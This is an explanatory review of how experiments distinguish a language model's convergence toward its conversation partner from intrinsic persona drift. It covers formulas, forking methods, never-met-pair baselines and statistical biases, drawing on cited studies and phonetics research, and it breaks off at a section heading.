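# How experiments separate partner-driven convergence from intrinsic persona drift in language models

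## Why one conversation cannot show what moved the persona

Persona drift happens when a language model moves away, during a conversation, from the character it showed at the start. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations. A model's persona is the character it shows in its replies, including its tone, opinions and role. Training gives every chatbot its own persona, called the default assistant, which appears unless someone asks for a different one. To change the persona, a developer usually writes a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that tells the model, for example, to play a nervous student or a hotel clerk.

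Drift is a problem whenever someone relies on the persona. Researchers who use a model to simulate a struggling student need the student to keep struggling, and a company that puts its safety rules in the system prompt needs the model to keep following them.

Two processes can produce drift. Partner-driven convergence is the part of the drift that moves the model towards its partner, and it would change direction if the partner were different. The partner is whoever or whatever produces the other side of the conversation, such as a person, another model, a simulated user or a fixed script. Intrinsic drift is the part that would occur with any partner. A single transcript, however long, cannot separate the two because it does not show how the model would have drifted with a different partner.

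### What changes during a conversation

A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while it talks. For each reply the model receives the conversation so far as one long text and continues it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write this text out for a model B that has the system prompt s_B and talks with a partner A. Before its i-th reply, B reads

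s_B, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …, aᵢ

where the a's are the partner's messages and the b's are the model's own. Each message is a turn, and one turn from each side makes a round. The context window is the longest text that a model can take in at once. Its unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word; LLaMA2-7B, a small open model of that period, had a window of 4,096 tokens.

Since the model's weights do not change during a conversation, any drift between the first reply and the eighth has to come from the text added to the context window in between. Chance also plays a part, because models choose words partly at random, but those words then become text that the model reads at the next turn. Several possible causes of drift change at once. By the eighth reply, the system prompt is further back and makes up a smaller share of the text, the partner has written eight messages, the model has written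 seven, and the topic has probably changed.

### An early experiment and its open question

Li and colleagues made an early measurement of drift that later papers still cite. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. The prompts came from a handmade set of 100, which included instructions to reply only in French and to answer everything with joy. To test whether one copy still followed its prompt in a given round, they returned to that point in the conversation, replaced the partner's message with a probe question, such as what it does in London as a tourist, and had that copy answer again. A short program then scored the answer between 0 and 1, for instance by the probability that it was in French.

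The score, averaged over 200 random pairs of prompts, fell markedly within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, with a drop of about 10%.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that the persona drifts because the model's attention to the system prompt decays. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention that went to the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped from one turn to the next. They acknowledge that this decline merely occurs together with the drift. They also built a remedy that forces more attention onto the prompt, which made the model follow its prompt better but somewhat reduced its general ability. This result is evidence that strengthening the prompt's influence reduces drift, but it is weaker evidence that a fading prompt caused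 the drift, because strengthening the prompt's influence would counter a pull from the partner just as well.

The same experiment contains signs of such a pull. When Li and colleagues probed B with the question that belonged to the partner's prompt, B gradually took up the partner's instruction while it lost its own. The evidence is weaker for a few of the instructions, such as the one to be joyful, because they are close to how a default assistant talks anyway.

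They then ran a control in which the partner's system prompt was empty. B still drifted, and they concluded that the partner's persona was not responsible. The control doesn't support that conclusion, because a chatbot with an empty prompt still has a persona, the default assistant. B would also move towards the default assistant if its own prompt stopped influencing it, so this control cannot distinguish a move towards the partner from a return to the default.

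Models newer than those of 2024 still drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations, comparing each model's behaviour after transcripts of long coding sessions with its behaviour after filler text. Some models drifted substantially and others much less. Neither model family nor the presence of a reasoning mode was enough on its own to predict how much a model drifted.

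### Five explanations for the same drift

The simplest explanation for a change in persona is that the model is copying its partner. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, and counted how often one of them abandoned its role and mirrored the other side. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and typically after seven or more turns. But agents in the customer's role echoed more often than those in the seller's role, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training data favour the company's side. If so, a customer agent that starts to talk like a hotel clerk may be copying the clerk or falling back into the service role it learned in training.

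A second possible cause is that the prompt's influence fades, and recent evidence on this is mixed. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play students with ADHD telling a neutral friend about their school day. Judges rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns. Reinserting the complete persona prompt at intervals slowed the later decline by 35–38% but did not stop it.

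Each fresh copy of the prompt stayed in the context for only one reply, so its limited effect is weak evidence against the prompt's distance being the whole cause. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by 0.82 points on average over the stretches with a reinserted prompt and fell by 5.19 over the stretches without one, although the latter figure includes the steep decline at the start. The prompt's presence clearly matters, but Leins and colleagues could not tell whether the students were losing their instructions or converging on a friend who showed no symptoms.

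A model may also imitate its own earlier turns. Once it has given a few flat answers, they remain in its context at every later turn as a pattern to continue. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) showed this for mistakes. The more errors the experimenters planted in a model's history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, beyond the effect of a long context. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) neutralised a model's past replies while keeping the history the same length, and later behaviour changed by amounts that varied with the model and the task. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that habits of style spread from turn to turn along with errors. These experiments mostly concern task performance, so applying them to personas is a plausible inference. Such imitation would preserve and perhaps enlarge any shift, including one that the partner started.

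A model can also return to its default assistant persona. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) followed seven models through extended dialogues and found that they tended to revert to their baseline behaviour as they lost their assigned personas. Fading of the prompt is a proposed cause, and one would expect it to lead back to the default assistant, but a model might also stop following its prompt and adopt some other behaviour.

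Finally, the topic may move both speakers. When a conversation turns to bereavement, both become gentler, and their personas appear to converge although neither has influenced the other. Drift also varies by topic. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), therapy and philosophy conversations with simulated users produced the most drift, while coding and writing conversations produced very little.

Two copies of a model can also converge because they share a default opinion on the topic. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) assigned two copies of a model opinions on subjects from climate change to pizza and had them argue for five rounds. The opinions moved closer together in five of six models. But when the researchers considered each factor separately, the model's default stance on the topic explained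 the shifts best. They warn that convergence between copies may come from the model and owe little to the exchange.

### Two pulls and one curve

A small piece of arithmetic makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that a persona has a position x on some scale, for example from cold to warm, and that after each turn it changes by

r(a − x) + k(p − x)

Here a is the position the model would drift toward without the partner's influence, p is the partner's position, and r and k are the strengths of the pulls toward a and p, respectively. With r = 0.1, the model moves a tenth of its distance to a each turn, not counting the partner's pull.

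Suppose two models both start at x = 0 and talk with a partner at p = 10. The responsive model has r = 0.1, a = 3 and k = 0.1. It would settle at 3 without the partner, which pulls it further. The indifferent model has r = 0.2, a = 6.5 and k = 0, so the partner has no effect on it. In the first turn the responsive model moves by 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3, and the indifferent model moves by 0.2 × 6.5 = 1.3. Their positions stay equal on every later turn.

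| Model and partner | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive, partner at 10 | 0 | 1.30 | 2.34 | 3.84 | 5.41 | 6.5 |
| Indifferent, partner at 10 | 0 | 1.30 | 2.34 | 3.84 | 5.41 | 6.5 |
| Responsive, partner at −10 | 0 | −0.70 | −1.26 | −2.07 | −2.91 | −3.5 |
| Indifferent, partner at −10 | 0 | 1.30 | 2.34 | 3.84 | 5.41 | 6.5 |

Multiplying out the formula gives a change per turn of (ra + kp) − (r + k)x, so the whole curve depends on just two numbers, ra + kp and r + k, which here are 1.3 and 0.2. Even an observer who knows the partner's position p has only two equations for three unknowns (r, a and k), so many other values fit equally well. With r = 0.07, a = 0 and k = 0.13, the persona would never have moved without the partner. With r = 0.05, a = −4 and k = 0.15, it would have moved in the opposite direction. All of these models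 produce the same first two rows of the table, and a longer conversation would only trace the same curve more precisely.

This affects a common way of analysing drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, and regressed the change at each turn on the current divergence. Drift stops at the level where the fitted line crosses zero. They estimated this level at 20.4 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, and at 17.6 when the model received reminders of its goal. The method can show whether drift levels off and where. For a position x that follows the two-pull formula, the slope would give the sum r + k and the crossing would give the endpoint, but the regression would not show how much of either is due to the partner.

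Changing the partner distinguishes the two models. With the partner at −10, the responsive model moves toward −3.5, while the indifferent one still moves toward 6.5. However, if the new partner sits exactly at a, as the default assistant may have done in the control run by Li and colleagues, the formula reduces to (r + k)(a − x) and the two strengths again can't be separated. Checking whether the model follows a partner's shifts during a conversation is a poor substitute for having an experimenter choose the partner's position, because the partner is replying to the model and both are replying to the topic.

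### Where the formula comes from and what it omits

Sociologists have long used equations of this type to model the spread of opinions. In DeGroot's 1974 model, people average their opinions with their neighbours'. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 model adds a pull back to each person's initial opinion. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) updates each agent's belief b to b + η(e − b) + ρ(b₀ − b), where e is the new evidence and b₀ the initial stance, and identifies this as a Friedkin–Johnsen update.

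The two-pull formula has the same shape but a different anchor. It uses a, where the model tends to end up, instead of b₀, where it began. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) tested both anchors on simulated discussions among 30 agents. A pull towards a fixed opinion, specific to the model and the topic, cut one measure of prediction error by up to 88%, while the weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04. Versions without any social influence often predicted very well. Probine and colleagues caution that the fixed opinion may reflect not only the model but also their prompts or how they measured stance. Still, the result favours a over b₀ as the second anchor.

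The formula treats r and k as constant. Brockers and colleagues, whose equation also combines a pull toward the partner with a pull toward the model's default stance, found that both pulls usually weaken within a few steps. The formula also reduces a persona's many dimensions to one, so it cannot represent a model moving in a direction that leads to neither a nor p.

It also has no memory. The next step depends only on the current x and p, so the persona should return all the way to a once a partner leaves. An actual language model still has the partner's messages and its own replies to them in its context, so some of the displacement may remain.

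Mutual amplification is also missing. When r and k are small, x always settles between a and p, and two copies that pull on each other meet at a. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, recall an apparent exception, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that, on each turn, each copy returned a slightly intensified version of the other's tendencies. Ko and Geiping use self-play, a conversation between two copies of one model, as the baseline for each model's own tendencies. If this explanation is right, self-play may end somewhere a single copy would not have reached alone.

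## Measuring distance to the partner and distance to the model's own baseline

To separate partner-driven convergence from intrinsic drift, an experimenter has to treat personas as positions in the same space and measure three of them: the model's at the end of the conversation, its partner's, and the one the model would have reached without that partner. Small errors in these positions matter a great deal because some of them look exactly like convergence.

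### What to measure, and where to ask

The most direct method is a questionnaire. Ko and Geiping, whose pairs of models debated social and policy topics, had each model rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after every turn. A separate model can also score each reply for traits such as flattery or agreement, and a program can count words in fixed categories, such as first-person pronouns or words for emotions. Text embeddings give a broader measure. An embedding model turns a reply into a list of numbers (384 in Ko and Geiping's experiment), and texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also read its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing. *The Assistant Axis* located a direction of drift in these activations.

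These measures can give different results. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the replies of one model, Grok 4.1, became similar to its partners' in embedding space while its stated opinions stayed apart from theirs. Judges also make errors. *Persistent Personas?* compared its judge model with a human rater. Their personality scores, on a five-point scale, were identical in 62% of cases and within one point of each other in 88%. The two agreed little more often than chance would predict on which of two answers to a general instruction was better.

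Embeddings capture the subject of a conversation as well as the speaker's persona, so two speakers who discuss the same mortgage will produce similar embeddings even if their personas differ. Ko and Geiping subtract the average embedding of all replies on a topic, which removes the topic's general effect but not the effect of side issues specific to one conversation.

Asking the same questions at every stage holds the subject constant. But if the experimenter asks them within the conversation, the questions and answers stay in the model's context and change what follows. A question about the model's character, for instance, cues its persona. To avoid this, the experimenter can fork the conversation, which means copying it at some turn. The experimenter asks the copy the question, records the answer and discards the copy, while the original continues undisturbed. The copy has the same text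 in its context, so it starts from exactly the same point as the original, which no experiment on people can achieve.

The probe questions of Li and colleagues already worked this way. *Persistent Personas?* applies the idea on a larger scale under the name of dialogue conditioning. From a dialogue of t rounds it takes n shortened copies, cut after round

kᵢ = ⌊i·t / (n − 1)⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

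where the brackets mean rounding down. With n = 10, the copies run from an empty history to the full dialogue in equal steps. Each copy then serves as the history for every question in several test sets, so one long dialogue supports more than a thousand test questions at each of ten points.

All those answers still come from one conversation. If something unusual happened in round 12, it carries over into every later fork, and asking more questions will not average it out. Researchers therefore have to estimate uncertainty from separately generated conversations. A fork also shows how the model answers a test question at that moment, which may differ from how it talks to its partner.

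### Three reference points

For a model playing a role, the useful reference points are the assigned persona, the default assistant and the partner. Distance from the assigned persona shows how far the model has drifted from its role, and the other two distances help show whether it has become more like the default assistant or the partner.

*Persistent Personas?* measured the first two. Luz de Araujo and four colleagues gave their seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, and also ran each model without a role. Each dialogue lasted more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues, the user's messages were interview questions about the character. In others, they were ordinary requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. All models and characters received messages from the same fixed lists,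 and each dialogue ran twice with the messages in a different order.

At each of the ten points, the researchers asked questions designed to reveal five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They compared the resulting profile with the character's known profile and with the same model's profile when it had no role. As the dialogues grew longer, the models' profiles moved away from the character's and towards their no-role profiles, particularly in dialogues made up of ordinary requests.

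Word counts support the same reading. At the start, certain combinations of words distinguished answers in character from answers without a role. For example, "Gaston" appeared together with "fights" in the first group, and "As an AI" appeared in the second. Over the dialogue, the character's combinations became rarer and the no-role combinations more common. By the last round, the number of combinations that separated the two groups had fallen by 41% (95% confidence interval 36.5–45.7%). The increase in no-role wording is more informative than the loss of the character's wording, because a model that was merely getting confused would lose the character's vocabulary without picking up the default assistant's.

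In the dialogues of ordinary requests, the quality of answers to general instructions rose and then declined both with and without a role. Without the no-role condition, a comparison of the last round with the first would have made the role look responsible for a change that long conversations bring about anyway. A baseline of the model's own behavior taken before the conversation is therefore often the wrong one, and a matched baseline from a conversation of the same length and kind is safer.

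The study does not measure distance to the partner. Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticise experiments with two models for mixing the effects of length with those of interaction, and their own fixed messages prevent a partner from reacting. But a user who asks for shortbread still invites an assistant-like answer. The models also lost their characters faster under such requests than under interview questions, even at equal length. Part of what looks like a return to the default may therefore be a response to the user.

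### From distances to directions

A distance shows how far a persona has moved but not which way. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, had models play clients who seek advice from another model. They put the same questions to the client before the dialogue and again at turn t, and defined drift as

1 − cos(E₀, Eₜ)

where E₀ and Eₜ are the embeddings of the two answers and the cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction. This is a distance to the client's own baseline, so a client that imitates its adviser and one that slips into some third character can get the same score. Luo and Laban had to check for imitation separately, with a judge model and human annotators. When they changed how the dialogue history was labelled, so that each model's own turns and its partner's turns always carried consistent labels, imitation of the partner's role fell from between 9% and 82% of conversations, depending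 on the pairing, to none by the human count. The average drift scores fell by at most 0.042. Whatever the drift score measures, imitation is at most a part of it.

Ko and Geiping combine distance with direction. Let o_A and o_B be the own baselines of models A and B, for which they use the position each model reaches in self-play, and let x_A and x_B be the positions the two reach in conversation with each other. The straight line from o_A to o_B is the axis, and its length is D = |o_B − o_A|. The partnerward pull on A is the share of that line that A has travelled:

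α_A = (x_A − o_A) · (o_B − o_A) / D²

The dot stands for multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the products. A pull of 0 means no movement along the axis and 1 means that A has gone as far as B's baseline. A negative pull means that A has moved away from it. The off-axis shift is the rest of the displacement, in units of D:

δ_A = |(x_A − o_A) − α_A (o_B − o_A)| / D

Two more quantities describe the pair. Pair contraction is the proportion by which the gap between the models has shrunk, and dominance compares the two pulls:

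C = 1 − |x_A − x_B| / D

dominance of A over B = α_B − α_A

Suppose a persona has only two dimensions, say warmth and formality. A's baseline is (0, 0), B's is (4, 0), and A ends at (1, 2). A's distance to B's baseline falls from 4 to √(3² + 2²) = 3.61, a drop of 10%, and its distance from its own baseline rises from 0 to √5 = 2.24. The pull is (1 × 4 + 2 × 0)/16 = 0.25, so A has moved a quarter of the way to B's baseline in warmth. The off-axis shift is 2/4 = 0.5, so A has moved twice as far in formality, where the two baselines are the same.

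If A had ended at (0.39, 0) instead, its distance to B's baseline would also be 3.61, with a pull of only 0.10. If it had ended at (1, 3), the pull would still be 0.25, but the distance would have grown to 4.24 and A would seem to have diverged. Distance to the partner thus mixes pull with sideways movement. Measuring both distances at once separates them again, because by Pythagoras

α = (D² + d_own² − d_partner²) / (2D²)

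where d_own and d_partner are the distances from A's endpoint to the two baselines. In the example this gives (16 + 5 − 13)/32 = 0.25.

The measures for the pair need the same care. The table keeps the baselines at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and varies the endpoints.

| Endpoints | Pull on A | Pull on B | Off-axis, A | Off-axis, B | Contraction | Dominance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at (1, 2), B at (4, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
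| Both at (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both at (3, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A at (0, 3), B at (4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A at (4, 0), B at (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the models have swapped personas. Each is now at the other's baseline, but contraction is zero because the distance between them hasn't changed.

These numbers don't establish what caused the movement. Suppose that A's own baseline in the plane example is an assigned persona and that its default assistant lies at (2, 4). The endpoint (1, 2) is then halfway to the default. A return to the default with no influence from B would explain the whole movement, and the pull of 0.25 would arise only because the default lies partly in B's direction. One remedy is to write the displacement as a weighted sum of two vectors, one from A's baseline to the default and one from A's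 baseline to the partner. Here the weights are 0.5 for the default and 0 for the partner. This method fails when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, as they do when the partner is itself a default assistant.

### When two models meet without influencing each other

A pull can be entirely spurious even when every position is exact. In the earlier example of a conversation about bereavement, suppose A starts at (0, 0), B starts at (4, 0), and both end at (2, 0), where the topic alone would have taken them. With their starting positions as baselines, A and B each have a pull of 0.5 and the contraction is complete, as in the second row of the table. A perfect compromise would give the same result.

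An experimenter can remove this illusion with a matched baseline, by running each model through the same topic for the same number of turns without the other. Both models would still end at (2, 0), leaving no movement to attribute to the partner. Ko and Geiping's self-play endpoints serve as this baseline, as long as two copies of a model do not amplify each other's habits.

In this example, however, the matched baselines coincide, so D is zero and the formulas for pull and contraction divide by zero. When D is small, small random differences between runs produce very large pulls in either direction. Pull is therefore meaningful only for pairs with well-separated baselines, and a few pairs with nearly identical baselines should not dominate an average over many pairs.

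### Starting distance and regression to the mean

Researchers who study human speech met a related problem earlier. People tend to take on the pronunciation of those they listen to, and phoneticians have often scored this as the drop in distance to the other speaker:

|before − partner| − |after − partner|

A positive score counts as convergence. Sanker and Cohen Priva (2019), in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence*, showed that random variation alone biases this score. A speaker's "before" value is only a sample of how they talk. If that sample is extreme, the next one will probably be nearer the average (regression to the mean), and since most partners are near the average too, the speaker appears to approach the partner. Speakers who start very close to their partner tend to appear to diverge, because almost any random change takes them further away.

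They tested this with simulated data in which no speaker influenced another. Each of 50 pairs of speakers had true values drawn at random, and the "before" and "after" measurements differed from those values only by noise. Over 10,000 repetitions, speakers who started further from their partner seemed to converge significantly more in 70.8% of repetitions, and speakers with extreme starting values did so in 24.7%. Chance should produce a significant result in this direction about 2.5% of the time.

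An experiment with human speakers shows how this bias can produce a significant result. In *Spontaneous Imitation of English Sibilants by Native and Non-Native Speakers*, Hauser, Graham and Zhang played twelve women English words with the pitch of the s-sounds artificially raised. Measured by the drop in distance, native Vietnamese speakers converged much more than monolingual English speakers. But the Vietnamese speakers had also started further from the recording's 10,649 Hz, at an average of 6,658 Hz compared with 7,717 Hz for the English speakers. The difference between the groups disappeared once the analysis accounted for these starting values. The significant result therefore depended on how convergence was scored, though with only two Vietnamese speakers, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of language background.

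The alternative that Sanker and Cohen Priva recommend, linear combination, predicts the later value from both baselines:

after = b₀ + b₁ × own baseline + b₂ × partner's baseline + error

Here b₁ measures how consistent speakers are and b₂ measures how much they converge. Noise in a speaker's own baseline lowers b₁, because an unusual sample predicts the next one poorly, but b₂ stays near zero if the partners had no effect. In the simulation, this method produced false links between starting distance and convergence only about as often as expected by chance. The method assumes that speakers and partners are not already alike. If talkative models mostly meet talkative partners, the partner's baseline helps predict the model's own true baseline, and some of the noise will affect b₂.

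MacLeod and Di Lonardo Burr (2022), in *Phonetic imitation of the acoustic realization of stress in Spanish*, used both linear combination and the drop in distance. Citing MacLeod's 2021 analysis, they note that real convergence and real divergence can also cancel in a group's average drop in distance, leaving a mean near zero. In their experiment, 48 Mexican women repeated words after a recording. Linear combination showed imitation of pitch, duration and loudness (b₂ = 0.32, 0.27 and 0.14), with no sign that speakers who began further from the recording imitated more. Because linear combination describes a group and cannot score a single word, they used the drop in distance for single words, despite its biases.

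The same objections apply to ranking language models by how much closer they came to their partners. A model with an unusual persona starts further from most partners, so it has more room to appear to converge.

### A noisy baseline counted twice

The partnerward pull uses the model's own baseline twice, as the starting point of the movement and as one end of the axis. If both come from a single noisy run, the pull will be biased even when the partner has no effect.

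To see why, let the true baselines be o and p, a distance D apart. Each measured position misses the true one by an independent random error whose average squared length is v. The measured own baseline is o + e and the partner's is p + f. Since there is no influence, the model's endpoint is o + g. The top of the fraction in the formula for the pull is then

(g − e) · (p − o + f − e)

Independent errors average out when multiplied together, and so does any error multiplied by the fixed distance p − o. The only product that survives is e · e, the error of the own baseline multiplied by itself, which averages v. The bottom of the fraction is |p − o + f − e|², which averages D² + 2v. The expected pull is therefore about

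v / (D² + 2v)

A model that its partner never influenced will show a false pull of 1/3 when D² = v, 0.08 when D² = 10v, and 0.01 when D² = 100v.

The formula is approximate because it divides one average by another. The approximation is good for embeddings with many dimensions, or when the analyst sums the numerators and denominators of many pulls separately before dividing. On a single scale, averaging separate pulls can give a different answer. For example, if the true baseline is 0, the partner is at 4 and the endpoint is at 0, the true pull is 0. A measured baseline of −1 gives a pull of 5/25 = 0.20, and one of +1 gives −3/9 = −0.33. Averaging these pulls gives −0.07, whereas summing before dividing gives (5 − 3)/(25 + 9) = 0.06, so the two methods err in opposite directions.

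With real influence, the expected result becomes

(αD² + v) / (D² + 2v)

so noise drags every pull towards one half. At D² = v, a true pull of 0.8 appears as 0.6 and a true pull of 0 as 0.33, and two very different models look rather alike. If the models differ in how much they vary from run to run, the v on top is the variance of the model whose pull is being measured, and 2v becomes the sum of the two variances. An erratic model will then look easily led and a steady one dominant, although neither has influenced the other.

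Ko and Geiping's formula has this structure, since it uses the same self-play endpoint as both the origin and the end of the axis. How much this biases their results depends on v, which they do not report. They repeated some self-play debates three times and found that the endpoints landed in comparable regions. Of the seven models in mixed pairings, the two with the largest pulls also had the most widely scattered self-play endpoints, as expected if the bias were present. But this scatter is across topics, so it only roughly indicates variation between runs. Claude Haiku also had fairly wide scatter but the smallest pull, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole ranking.

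Independent baseline runs remove the false pull. The analyst uses one run of the model's baseline for the origin and another for the model's end of the axis. No error is then multiplied by itself, and the numerator averages zero when there is no influence. The denominator is still too large, which makes real pulls look smaller. At D² = v, for example, a true pull of 0.6 would appear as 0.2. To correct this, the analyst can measure the axis twice, with fresh runs of both models each time, and replace its squared length with the product of the two measurements, which averages D². An easier but partial solution is to average many runs for each baseline. Averaging ten runs divides v by ten, so when D² equals the single-run v, the false pull drops from 0.33 to 0.08.

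### A floor for the off-axis shift

Noise also inflates the off-axis shift, and independent baselines don't prevent this. A length cannot be negative, so random errors in different directions do not cancel. In a space with many dimensions, a model with no partner influence or drift will show a squared off-axis shift of about 2v/(D² + 2v), minus the square of the false pull. At D² = v, this is 2/3 − 1/9 = 5/9, or a shift of about 0.75. Such a model would appear to have moved a third of the way to its partner while also shifting substantially in a direction unrelated to the partner. Noise likewise inflates any plain distance from the model's own baseline, including the drift score in *SPASM*, so two runs that differ only by chance will usually have a distance above zero.

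The off-axis shift therefore needs a threshold. The simplest way to set one is to repeat the own-baseline conversation, treat its endpoint as if the model had reached it with the partner, and calculate the off-axis shift on the same axis. Only the part of a shift above this threshold can count as a real change of direction.

Ko and Geiping estimated a noise floor from the spread of each model's self-play endpoints across topics. The models' average raw shifts were between 0.73 and 0.89, and their floors were between 0.65 and 0.95. Only three of the seven models had shifts clearly above their floors. This method is probably too strict because it counts any real differences in a model's behavior across topics as noise. Ko and Geiping also subtract the floor directly from the raw shift, which may understate the real shift. If the real shift and the noise are independent, their squares add. For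 Gemini Flash, with a raw shift of 0.87 and a floor of 0.68, direct subtraction leaves 0.19, while subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives about 0.54.

Averaging positions across topics before measuring the gap changes the quantity being measured. For example, the baselines of A and B might differ by (4, 0) on each of two topics, and after the conversations the models might differ by (2, 3) on one topic and (2, −3) on the other. Within each topic, the gap has shrunk from 4 to 3.61, a contraction of 10%. If the analyst averages across topics first, the differences in the second coordinate cancel, so the gap is (2, 0) and the contraction is 50%. Ko and Geiping found the same effect in their data, where mean contraction was 23.6% when they compared endpoints topic by topic and 44.0% when they averaged first. The sign of the dominance score differed between the two methods for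 7 of the 17 pairs.

They prefer the by-topic figure, which does describe individual conversations better. But it is also biased, because noise widens both the gap between the baselines and the gap between the endpoints, which brings their ratio closer to 1. The lower figure may therefore understate how much the models approached each other. Running each pair several times on the same topic would settle this, since averaging those runs reduces the noise without cancelling real differences between topics.

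## Comparing real pairs with pairs that never met

Two speakers can resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. They may be copies of one model, discuss the same topic, or both return to the default assistant persona as their assigned personas fade. Conversations also tend to start with greetings and end with thanks, so speakers at the same stage can sound alike.

In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) took transcripts of everyday conversations, replaced one side with turns drawn at random from the rest of the collection, and found that the resulting exchanges still shared words and grammatical structures. A similarity score therefore means little unless the analyst knows what the same kinds of speakers would score without any contact. The analyst can get this baseline from never-met pairs, which are pairs of speakers from different conversations, compared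 as if they had talked to each other.

### Building never-met pairs

The procedure is as follows.

1. Run many conversations on the same topic, with the same instructions, and give the model a range of different partners.
2. Choose a similarity score and calculate it for each real pair at a given turn, for example between the model's tenth reply and its partner's tenth message.
3. Keep the model's reply, but replace the partner's message with one from another conversation on the same topic and at the same turn number. Calculate the score again.
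4. Repeat this with many other conversations, average the results, and subtract this average from the average for real pairs.
5. To check whether chance could explain the difference, shuffle the partners among the conversations thousands of times and count how often a shuffled set is at least as similar as the real one.

The shuffling matters because pairs that never met are not independent of each other. A hundred conversations yield 100 × 99 = 9,900 such pairs, but these provide only as much evidence as the hundred conversations they come from.

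The responsive and indifferent models from the two-pull example both end at 6.5 after a long conversation with a partner at 10. With a partner at −10, the responsive model ends at −3.5, while the indifferent one still ends at 6.5.

| Model | Distance to its real partners | Distance after swapping the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 3.5 and 6.5 (average 5) | 16.5 and 13.5 (average 15) |
| Indifferent | 3.5 and 16.5 (average 10) | 16.5 and 3.5 (average 10) |

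The responsive model is 10 points closer to its real partners than to the swapped ones, while the indifferent model is, on average, equally close to both.

This only works if the partners differ. If both had been at 10, the responsive model would have ended at 6.5 both times and the swap would have changed nothing, even though the partner had moved it from the 3 where it would have settled alone. An analyst who wants to detect a pull towards the partner's persona can therefore match never-met partners on topic and turn number to remove rival explanations, but should not match them on persona, because that would remove the effect.

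The comparison rules out the shared model, the shared topic and the stage of the conversation as explanations for any extra similarity in real pairs, because they make never-met pairs just as similar. It also rules out both personas fading towards the same default. It does not rule out the effect of a subtopic that comes up in only one conversation. For example, one conversation about what makes a good day may turn to a grandmother's garden and another to office deadlines, and each subject will affect the wording and mood of both speakers. The partner may well have brought up the garden, but a model that follows a change of subject hasn't necessarily taken on its partner's persona.

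One way to reduce this problem is to adjust for shared words, which can change the results substantially. When Healey and colleagues did this, they found that people shared less grammar with the turn just before theirs than with a random one. People often reused each other's words in a new construction, for instance to disagree or to correct. However, if a persona spreads partly through its vocabulary, the adjustment also removes some of the influence that the analyst is looking for.

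### Copies that overlap with or without contact

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) matched their never-met pairs unusually closely. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it, and compared them with 42 human pairs. People who play this game usually settle on short names for the shapes, such as "the batman". To create the never-met pairs, Wang and colleagues combined rounds from different games that involved the same shape and whose positions in their games differed by at most two rounds. Where possible, they also matched the number of turns and whether the round succeeded.

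On average, 97.9% of an agent's turns contained wording shared with its real partner, compared with 98.2% in never-met pairs. Among people, only about one turn in five contained wording shared with the real partner, but the odds of shared wording were almost seven times those in never-met pairs. Looking at the real pairs alone would have suggested that the agents adapted to each other far more than people do.

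The result is strong evidence that copies of a model can overlap without contact, but weaker evidence that the agents had no influence on each other. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so almost every turn was bound to contain something shared, and influence could hardly raise the score. When Wang and colleagues counted how much wording the agents shared in each round, real pairs shared modestly more in the middle rounds than pairs that had never met. Both players were also the same model with the same instructions, so their personas had little room to converge.

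### Grammar rules in the two halves of a conversation

Personas that differ from the start provide a better test, and grammar is convenient to measure because speakers rarely choose it deliberately. "We gave the policeman a toy" and "we gave a toy to the policeman" mean the same thing but follow different rules for building a verb phrase. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, can list the rules each sentence uses.

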